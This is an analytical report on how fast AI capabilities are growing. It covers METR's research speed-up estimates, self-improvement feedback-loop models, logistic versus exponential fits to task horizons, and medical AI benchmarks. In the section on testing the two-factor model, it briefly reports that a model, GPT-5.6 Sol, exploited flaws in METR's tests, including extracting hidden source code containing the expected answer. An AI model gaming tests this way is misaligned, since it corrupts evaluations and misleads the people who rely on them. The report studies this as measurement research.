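The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot examine.

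Faster progress does not by itself show a feedback loop either. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their index had already nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They connect this with reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem before answering. Their detection method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

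Employees' estimates are far higher than 1.9. The Indian Express reports that those using Anthropic's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people may misjudge how much they would have done without AI. Even if the estimate is accurate, research would not necessarily go 12 times faster. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster.

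Other company figures also measure activity more than results. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's comparison of decisions about what to do next in a research project is closer to a measure of research skill. Its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

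Anthropic has been slow to declare a dramatic acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026, the company said in its share sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. METR's central estimate of the speed-up is just below two, with a wide confidence interval, so the estimate alone does not settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

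In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable. After METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

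### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues worked out what it would take for the acceleration to compound. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. In their model this depends on the product of three numbers:

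S = r × e × c

Here r is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. If S is above 1, each gain in efficiency produces a larger one and progress accelerates. If S is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and compute. The loop alone produces steady exponential growth only if S is exactly 1.

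Staff and chips multiplied every year over the last decade, so the exponential progress of those years is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, since efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and c at 6.5. With these values, S exceeds 1 only if a one-point gain on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers had reported earlier in 2026 and spread it over the 16 index points gained since February 2025. This gives about 9% per point, which makes S about 0.56.

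In the model's long run, a loop of that strength still makes efficiency grow 1/(1 − S) times as fast as it would without the loop, or about 2.3 times as fast. A laboratory could double its pace, as Anthropic may have done, and then settle at the new speed. METR's finding is therefore compatible with the conclusion that the loop is not self-sustaining.

The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research. But they also expect e to rise as models improve, and an average since early 2025 would not show a recent increase. Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain from the company's best internal model that was twice the gain they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the 15% requirement if the newer model was less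 than about five index points better.

In a note on the paper, two of the economists call their calibration very loose and a first draft (METR (2026)). They list many bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more doubtful. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Part of his case was that no acceleration was visible, and METR's findings have since weakened that part.

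His argument from diminishing returns has more support. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has advanced quickly by working very persistently through many fairly easy problems. This would explain a burst of progress, but its length would depend on the number of easy problems.

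Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly that friction will slow progress, because adding more AI agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste. It forecasts large advances that will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, so no one can test the forecast until a scale is specified.

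The most extreme scenario is an intelligence explosion, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this can happen only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months. The intervals 12, 6, 3 and so on add up to 24 months, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. But if no generation can take less than a month, growth settles at one doubling a month, which is very fast but still exponential.

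Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up progress in every field. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in work whose results a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. AI could then become much better at improving AI without improving nearly as fast at work that is harder to check, including much of medicine.

### What could limit the inputs

If the loop does not sustain itself, the pace of progress depends on how long people can keep multiplying the inputs. Some limits would slow growth without stopping it, and others would set a ceiling.

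Electricity mainly affects the growth rate, because power stations and grid connections take time to build but people can keep building them. Local opposition to data centres also mainly affects the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist, which counted at least 20 American projects cancelled over such opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled in three years.

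Chip supply also limits the rate. Training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year while the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold, so the largest training runs have taken up a growing share of that capacity. If the largest run used a tenth of world capacity, then at these rates the largest run a little over seven years later would need all of it. After that, training compute could grow only 3.3-fold a year. By Ho and colleagues' formula, this would lower progress on the index from 0.55 to about 0.50 units a year, a hardly noticeable difference. A shortage of memory chips would also limit training compute by slowing the growth of total capacity.

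The size of the economy limits how much can be spent on training. A training budget of $1 billion that triples every year reaches $59 trillion after ten years, about half of what the world economy now produces annually. The limit could rise if AI made the economy grow much faster, but there is little sign of that yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Even if spending reached its limit, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would continue to improve AI's capabilities.

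Whether data limits progress depends on the kind of data. Filtering the text used in the first stage of training seems to give a one-time boost. Cunningham and colleagues think data for later stages may be easier to expand, and that AI could help create it. A computer can generate programming exercises and mark the answers immediately, but it cannot shorten the years it takes to learn whether a treatment worked. Data could therefore limit progress in medicine long after it stops doing so in software.

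Companies and governments can also decide to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading laboratories to do so. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

A short pause would change a ten-year forecast much less than a lasting slowdown. If every laboratory stopped for three months and then resumed at the old rate, each milestone would arrive about three months late. If they instead agreed to lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, and kept to it for ten years, total growth would fall from a factor of about a billion to about 33,000. Forecasters cannot predict from past trends in compute or capability whether laboratories will do this.

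## Can exponential growth be told apart from growth that is about to level off?

Every input to AI progress has some limit, so growth in capability will slow eventually. Until a logistic curve gets close to its inflection point, it differs from an exponential by less than the usual error in METR's measurements, so checking whether the latest models have fallen below the exponential trend would give forecasters little early warning.

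### The logistic curve and its matching exponential

The formula for a logistic curve is

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the inflection point and r the growth rate at the start. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost identical to the exponential

g(t) = K e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the logistic curve f by its matching exponential g gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − f/K. The logistic curve is therefore below the exponential by the fraction f/K, the share of the ceiling it has reached. Its relative growth rate is lower by the same fraction, at r(1 − f/K) instead of r.

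| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Exponential ÷ logistic | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 doubling times |
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 3.2 doubling times |
| 25% | 25% | 1.33 | 1.6 doubling times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | none |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | passed 3.2 doubling times ago |

The last column uses the doubling time from the start of the curve. If that doubling time is four months, capability takes about 13 months to grow from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it.

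METR (2026) reports a factor-of-two error for its time horizons. With an error that large, a forecaster cannot detect the shortfall from a single reading until capability is at about half its ceiling. Averaging several readings can reduce the error, because random errors partly cancel. If 16 readings had independent errors of a factor of two, the error in their average would be about 19%. But METR tests different models on the same tasks, so the errors in its readings are not independent. The forecaster also has to estimate r from the same readings, and a slightly lower estimate can make a slight slowdown look like exponential growth.

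Early data show the current level and the growth rate but give almost no information about the ceiling, because doubling the ceiling K and making the inflection point t₀ one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and has been doubling every four months. One logistic curve through that point has a ceiling of 100 hours and reaches its inflection point in a little over two years. Another has a ceiling of a million hours and reaches its own in more than six and a half years. Up to today, the two curves never differ by more than about 1%.

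Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examined forecasts made with S-shaped curves (sigmoids). They found that the curves often fit past data impressively but tend to predict poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. They attribute this to growth-phase data containing little information about the damping term, the part of the equation that slows growth. For a logistic curve, growth per unit of time is rf − (r/K)f². The second term is the damping, and when f is 1% of the ceiling K, it is a hundredth of the first.

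### Four curves through the same data

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis on LessWrong, fitted four shapes of trend to METR's results from the enlarged task suite. All four described the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

| Shape of trend | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
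| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages with large uncertainty. For the 125-year horizon, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 on the exponential trend and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic one. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the re-analysis treats the human completion times as known exactly.

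The power-law curve could bend up or down, and when fitted to the data it bent upwards. The data therefore showed no gradual slowdown up to that point, though a ceiling could still have taken effect later. The re-analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Fitting it to the data barely changed the date assumed at the start, so the data gave as little information about whether growth was about to explode as about whether it was about to level off.

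A bend in METR's graph could also come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty for AI should keep rising with task length at the same rate as it does for present tasks. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours turned out to be only slightly harder than tasks of 50 hours, horizons would rise sharply even though the models were improving at their usual pace. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, horizons would seem to level off. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how difficulty changes with task length before interpreting a jump. Their method also estimates ability, which can be plotted directly.

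### A logistic fit to METR's horizons

The best-known argument that METR's curve is already levelling off is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania. The paper fits a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It puts the curve's inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but theirs had its inflection point far in the future.

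Their logistic curve also seemed to fit much better, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This error is the average of the squared gaps between a curve and each model's horizon. Taking the square root gives a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

But METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the horizons themselves. On a logarithmic scale, a 30% error counts the same for every model. In raw minutes, a 30% error on GPT-2's two seconds adds 0.0001 to the sum of squares, while a 30% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 2,700, some 27 million times as much. In effect, the last few models determine the fit.

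A curve like theirs, drawn through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the same inflection date and a ceiling of 210 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. METR's figure on the same task suite was 5.4 minutes, about fifty times longer. Yet in raw minutes, that error is no larger than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 3%.

Fitting the curves to raw minutes would make sense if METR measured every horizon to within the same number of minutes. Its errors are closer to a constant percentage, so the raw fit gives the most weight to the models whose horizons are least certain in minutes. The comparison of 27 with 340 also favors the logistic curve, because only that curve was chosen to make that number small and because it has three parameters while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that differences in fitting method and number of parameters make their comparisons unfair.

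### Testing the ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. The inflection date lies between the releases of o3, which had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original suite, and Grok 4, which had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve must have been at roughly 100 to 110 minutes then, which implies a ceiling of about 200 to 220 minutes.

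One model had already passed that ceiling when the paper came out. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, and in January METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same original suite. The 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this estimate alone could not refute the curve. But the result was public, and Ge and colleagues' data ended just before it.

Later models scored much higher, with Claude Opus 4.6 at almost 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours or more. METR measured both on the enlarged suite, which raised recent models' scores by up to 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it to only about 5 hours 40 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's score. Even without the public tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 7 hours 11 minutes, well above the raised ceiling.

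Comparing models on the enlarged suite alone avoids the problem. A quantity on a logistic curve less than doubles after its inflection point. Because o3 came out shortly before the supposed inflection, the fit limits later models to slightly more than twice its horizon. On the enlarged suite, o3's horizon is 121 minutes and Opus 4.6's is about 719, almost six times as long, so the single logistic fit has failed. The errors are large, but they would have to be very large, and in the right directions, for the ceiling to be at twice o3's level.

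### Stacked logistic curves

Ge and colleagues' other model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improved as companies used more data and larger networks. The other is the reasoning that companies later trained models to do. In simplified notation, the horizon is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × s)

where b is the quality of the base model, s the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, s is zero. Both b and s follow logistic curves over time, each with its own inflection point.

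In this account, base models improved exponentially at first, then slowed as further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning arrived just in time to keep the overall trend going. The fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the data. It puts the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. But nearly all the models in the data after October 2024 use reasoning, so the data can hardly show how base models would have improved without it.

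To support the idea, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler case, a product of k logistic curves that all have the same steepness and a ceiling of 1:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time, and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Up to time 0, the product grows roughly like e^(kx). From then until the last inflection point, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), and afterwards it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

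The growth rate in the middle phase is about k − x/α, so it declines steadily. With three technologies, the rate is about 3 at the start, 2 after the first technology levels off, 1 after the second does, and finally 0. On a logarithmic scale, the curve bends downwards throughout. It can look fairly straight for a while, but its growth rate cannot rise, so it does not fit the shortening of METR's measured doubling time since 2023.

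Growth can speed up in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data. Before reasoning exists, the factor for it equals 1 and has no effect. As reasoning improves, the factor rises towards 1 + γ₂ and adds to whatever growth the base model still provides. If a new technology of this kind arrived every two years and eventually multiplied the horizon by ten, the horizon would keep doubling about every seven months on average, even though the gains from each technology would level off. An exponential trend can thus consist entirely of S-curves, provided that new ones keep coming at the same rate and with the same effect.

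Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's extrapolation as a bet that more breakthroughs will come. They think the bet may prove right, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they see no guarantee. They say that judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the field, and that curve-fitting cannot answer the question.

The fit is weak evidence for their version. Its squared error was 204, lower than the 340 for METR's simple exponential but much higher than the single logistic curve's 27. When they replaced the two logistic curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, which they took as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible within their model. But METR's exponential is almost a special case of the double exponential, with the reasoning term set close to zero, so the double exponential could have scored about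 340 or better if they had fitted it to minimize squared error. They fitted it instead to reproduce the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, so the scores reflect the fitting method as much as the shape of progress.

### Has anyone tested the two-factor model?

The two-factor curve and METR's trend give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, so no earlier measurement could distinguish them. After that, the two-factor curve flattens while METR's trend keeps climbing.

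By then the best models had reached time horizons of 16 hours, beyond which METR's suite is unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success instead of a failure can change the horizon by more than the gap between the two curves.

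The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks, provides the first measurements from after the point where the exponential and levelling-off curves diverge. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

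The two-factor model probably doesn't allow a horizon as long as a working week, which is about 40 hours. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of about six hours in early June 2026, and the two-factor curve should be close to that. After its inflection point, s can at most double, and so can b, which passed its own inflection point in 2024. The horizon could therefore grow less than fourfold from about six hours, to under 24 hours.

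This is evidence against the level of the fitted curve. It is weaker evidence against the claim that progress would slow in the second half of 2026, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had already overshot both the two-factor curve and METR's long-run trend that spring. Testing the slowdown itself would require measurements on the same tasks from before and after July, and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is at best an indirect substitute. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real research work grew slowly from June to October, which fits a slowdown, but this finding covers one company and a different kind of task. The predicted plateau has therefore barely been tested, and the little evidence from METR's own tasks goes against it.

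Ge and colleagues write that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that both deserve consideration. They concede that they judged their curves on the same data they had fitted them to, that no one has validated the assumption that technologies multiply, and that splitting progress into two parts leaves out much else. The work later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper with a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still states that the paper does not attempt a rigorous forecast. Someone who reads only the title will be more confident than the analysis justifies.

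### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to this kind of argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but he objects that this doesn't show when the curve will bend, and that people tend to assume it will bend just when they are doing their analysis.

Alexander's examples include United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, where forecasters kept predicting that the decline would ease, but it continued at the same pace. Official forecasters of solar power repeatedly predicted that new installations would level off after a record year, but installations kept growing. Alexander gives first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" to Ge and colleagues, and reproduces a chart that compares their curve with the next model released.

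These cases show that experts can predict a plateau too early several times in a row, but not how often they do so, because Alexander chose the cases for that mistake. A fair count would also include people who extended a trend that then stopped. Extending the trend in his own chart of airspeed records would have been an error of this second kind. By his account, aircraft went through three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by a better one. This matches the stacked curve in Ge and colleagues' model, but the last generation levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour and no further breakthrough came, because no one had enough reason to pay for a successor.

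Airspeed also shows what a well-founded forecast of a plateau requires. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last generation of engines, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next generation. For AI, forecasters can estimate what data centres cost and how many of them companies can build. They know much less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, or why scaling laws hold.

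### How long an unexplained trend should last

For a trend whose causes are a complete mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The reasoning behind it is often called Gott's argument, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose that a trend has lasted a years and that you come across it at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will end within the next y years if that share is greater than a/(a + y), and the chance of this is

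P = y / (a + y)

Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. If one last erupted ten minutes ago, and you know nothing else about geysers, the chance that it will erupt within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If the other last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance that it will erupt in that hour is about one in 880 million.

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/(2 + 7), or 22%. The chance reaches one half at seven more years, which is the median remaining life. Alexander calls this the average, but the formula gives an infinite average because very long lives remain too likely. A 95% range for the remaining life runs from about two months to 273 years.

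For a ten-year forecast, the same formula gives a 59% chance that the trend will end within the decade and a 41% chance that it will last the whole ten years. An end to the trend means any lasting change in its shape, including speeding up. A slowdown would not stop progress altogether, so AI could still reach a given capability, but later.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Lasts ten more years |
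|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (rapid growth of training compute) | 16 years | 11% | 62% |
| 2017 (Alexander's earlier alternative) | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 (start of METR's series) | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| 2024 (faster doubling of horizons) | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

Alexander admits that starting the count in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. He says one should count from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours a later date. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half its long-run figure. If that difference reflects a real change, the trend people now want to extrapolate is two years old, and under the rule it has only a one-in-six chance of lasting another ten years.

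The rule also assumes that the trend's age did not affect when you chose to look at it. That is reasonable for a tourist who happens to pass a geyser, but less so for AI, where people ask how long progress will last because it has already gone far enough to alarm them and attract enormous investment. If people ask such questions in the second half of a trend's life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years doubles to 44%, and it cannot last another ten. If they ask in the first half, it cannot end within two years, and its chance of lasting another ten rises to 82%. No one knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI.

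We also know something about what causes AI progress. The formula gives the trend a 12% chance of lasting another 50 years. At one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 16 hours would then be trillions of times the age of the universe. We can rule that out because computing power costs money and the world economy is finite, so most of that 12% should be moved to an earlier end of the trend. Over shorter periods, knowing the causes can justify more confidence in the trend, for instance if companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centres for the next two years. Alexander himself asks what the formula's probability distribution could mean for AI, and he offers the rule only as a default for people who distrust detailed models.

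He uses it to shift the burden of proof onto those who claim that AI will never reach some worrying level. In his view, they should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they do not expect the trend to last about as long again. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who are confident that the trend will continue. By his figures, there is a 41% chance of ten more years at the present pace and a 22% chance that it will end within two years, so anyone who is 90% sure of either outcome needs evidence strong enough to justify the difference.

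## How much has medical AI improved in ten years?

The growth rates in the previous sections come mostly from software tasks, so we can't infer from them that medical AI is improving at the same rate. Medical AI has its own record in reading images, answering medical questions, and trials with doctors and patients. Only the exam scores resemble exponential growth, and only when converted to odds. They reached the test's ceiling around the end of 2024.

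### Reading images, from one disease to 146

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network trained on about 128,000 photographs of the retina to identify patients whose diabetes had damaged their eyes enough to need a specialist. On two separate sets of test photographs, the network reached an AUC of 0.99. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

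Two similar results followed within about a year. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) reported in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* that their network matched 21 dermatologists at telling skin cancers from harmless growths. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that theirs beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. All three studies used stored images and narrow questions.

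The retinal result already had an AUC of 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement. Later progress in image reading consisted largely of moving to harder images and to more diseases at once.

DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, at first built one model per disease. Its PANDA model (2023) looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, where radiologists can barely see it. According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese press report, PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed among 20,530 people. Models for stomach and colorectal cancer followed. Each new disease took two to three years of collecting cases, labelling them and testing, and one of the engineers wondered whether they would finish in a lifetime. At two years per condition, a single team would need almost three centuries to cover 146 conditions.

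In September 2026, DAMO Academy, the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University and other institutions published a broader model, DAMO RADAR, in *Science*. It looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs on contrast-enhanced CT scans. Each scan contains hundreds of images, the organs overlap, and many tissues have similar densities. The model was trained on more than 400,000 CT examinations, according to Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans*.

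RADAR avoids the labelling work by learning from the reports that hospitals already keep with their scans. Earlier models matched a whole scan to a whole report, but they tended to miss lesions, which are small and surrounded by healthy tissue. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) explains that RADAR first identifies each organ and then links it to the part of the report that describes it. To judge a new scan, it compares each organ with one phrase describing the disease and another describing its absence, and highlights suspicious areas for the radiologist.

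On 39,160 real examinations, the average AUC across the 146 conditions was 0.913. At eight outside centres, where between 68 and 136 of the conditions occurred, it was about 0.895, a small drop of the kind that often occurs when medical AI is used at a new hospital. On 27,267 emergency scans, the average for 17 acute conditions was 0.904. For four cancers with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists, the AUC ranged from 0.891 to 0.984.

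These figures are lower than the 0.99 for retinal photographs ten years earlier, but the task is far harder. They also don't show how many false alarms a model raises when it looks for 146 conditions at once, which matters a great deal to radiologists. If it wrongly flagged each absent condition in 1% of patients, it would raise about 1.5 false alarms per scan.

The research team also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans from 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, including all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones. The comparison somewhat favours the model because, as 澎湃新闻 notes, a diagnosis in practice usually also draws on the patient's complaints, medical history and laboratory results.

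With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of true cases they caught, rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. English-language accounts, including NDTV Profit's *AI Model That Can Detect Cancer And 150 Conditions?*, reported the first figure as 10% fewer missed diagnoses, which is usually a smaller improvement. For example, if radiologists catch 70% of cases without help, a 10% rise in sensitivity takes them to 77%, and the share they miss falls from 30% to 23%, or by almost a quarter.

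All of this evidence comes from past cases. Syfrah's *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology* (2025), which reproduces the project's registry entry, lists the project as an observational study of a retrospective cohort. DAMO Academy offers the model for research only and, as Qazinform reports, wants prospective studies before hospitals use it on patients.

*Merlin* describes another broad model besides RADAR, which researchers trained on just 15,331 abdominal CT scans, together with diagnosis codes and reports. It matched or exceeded specialist models on every task in the comparison, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*. *Pillar-0* (2025) reports a radiology model that detected brain haemorrhage with an AUC above 0.95 using a twentieth of the training data that its most data-efficient rival needed. For rare diseases, which have few scans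 to train on, needing less data may matter more than another point of AUC.

### Does broader coverage amount to exponential growth?

A proponent could point to the number of conditions, which rose from one in 2016 to 146 in 2026. That is 7.2 doublings in ten years, or one every 17 months, a rate similar to some versions of Moore's law.

But the number of doublings depends on what the researchers counted. Merlin's developers tested it on 31 findings that a radiologist might report, on 692 disease categories drawn from health records, and on 752 tasks in all. Measured from one disease in 2016, the same model would represent about five doublings if we count the 31 findings and about nine and a half if we count the 752 tasks. An additional condition also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, since a simple cyst and an early pancreatic tumour each count as one.

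Measuring a growth rate for image reading would require repeating the same test on comparable scans every year or two for a decade. The studies here cover different organs, diseases and kinds of scan, and compare AI with different doctors. They show that image reading has improved a great deal, especially in breadth, but they don't support any particular growth curve.

### Licensing-exam questions

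For medical question answering, researchers have repeatedly used the same test, MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and mock exams. In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex on holiday. Given his test results, the test-taker has to choose the most likely cause, which is chlamydia. Researchers usually report results on the American questions.

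The best system in 2020 searched medical textbooks for relevant passages and then used a language model to choose an answer. It answered 36.7% of questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists later results of up to 50.3% and reports 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, and *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports 91.1% for Med-Gemini.

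OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, has the highest score on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, at 96.52%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released about a year later, scored slightly lower. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running the test on new ones because it considers the test saturated.

### From accuracy to odds

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but odds have no upper limit. If *p* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, then

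odds = p / (1 − p)

which is the number of right answers for every wrong one. An accuracy of 50% gives odds of 1, 80% gives 4, and 99% gives 99. The last column below shows how fast the odds doubled between one row and the next.

| Date | System | Accuracy | Odds | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Best method of Jin and colleagues | 36.7% | 0.58 | |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | 2.1 | 15 months |
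| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | 6.4 | 3 months |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1% | 10.2 | 16 months |
| December 2024 | o1 | 96.5% | 27.7 | 6 months |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.4% | 26.5 | no growth |

Accuracy gains slowed sharply after May 2023. Models had gained about 50 percentage points in the 32 months before that date, or 1.6 a month, but gained only 10 in the following 19 months, or 0.5 a month. The odds of a correct answer, however, doubled about every nine months in both periods, so exponential growth describes the odds quite well for the four years up to December 2024.

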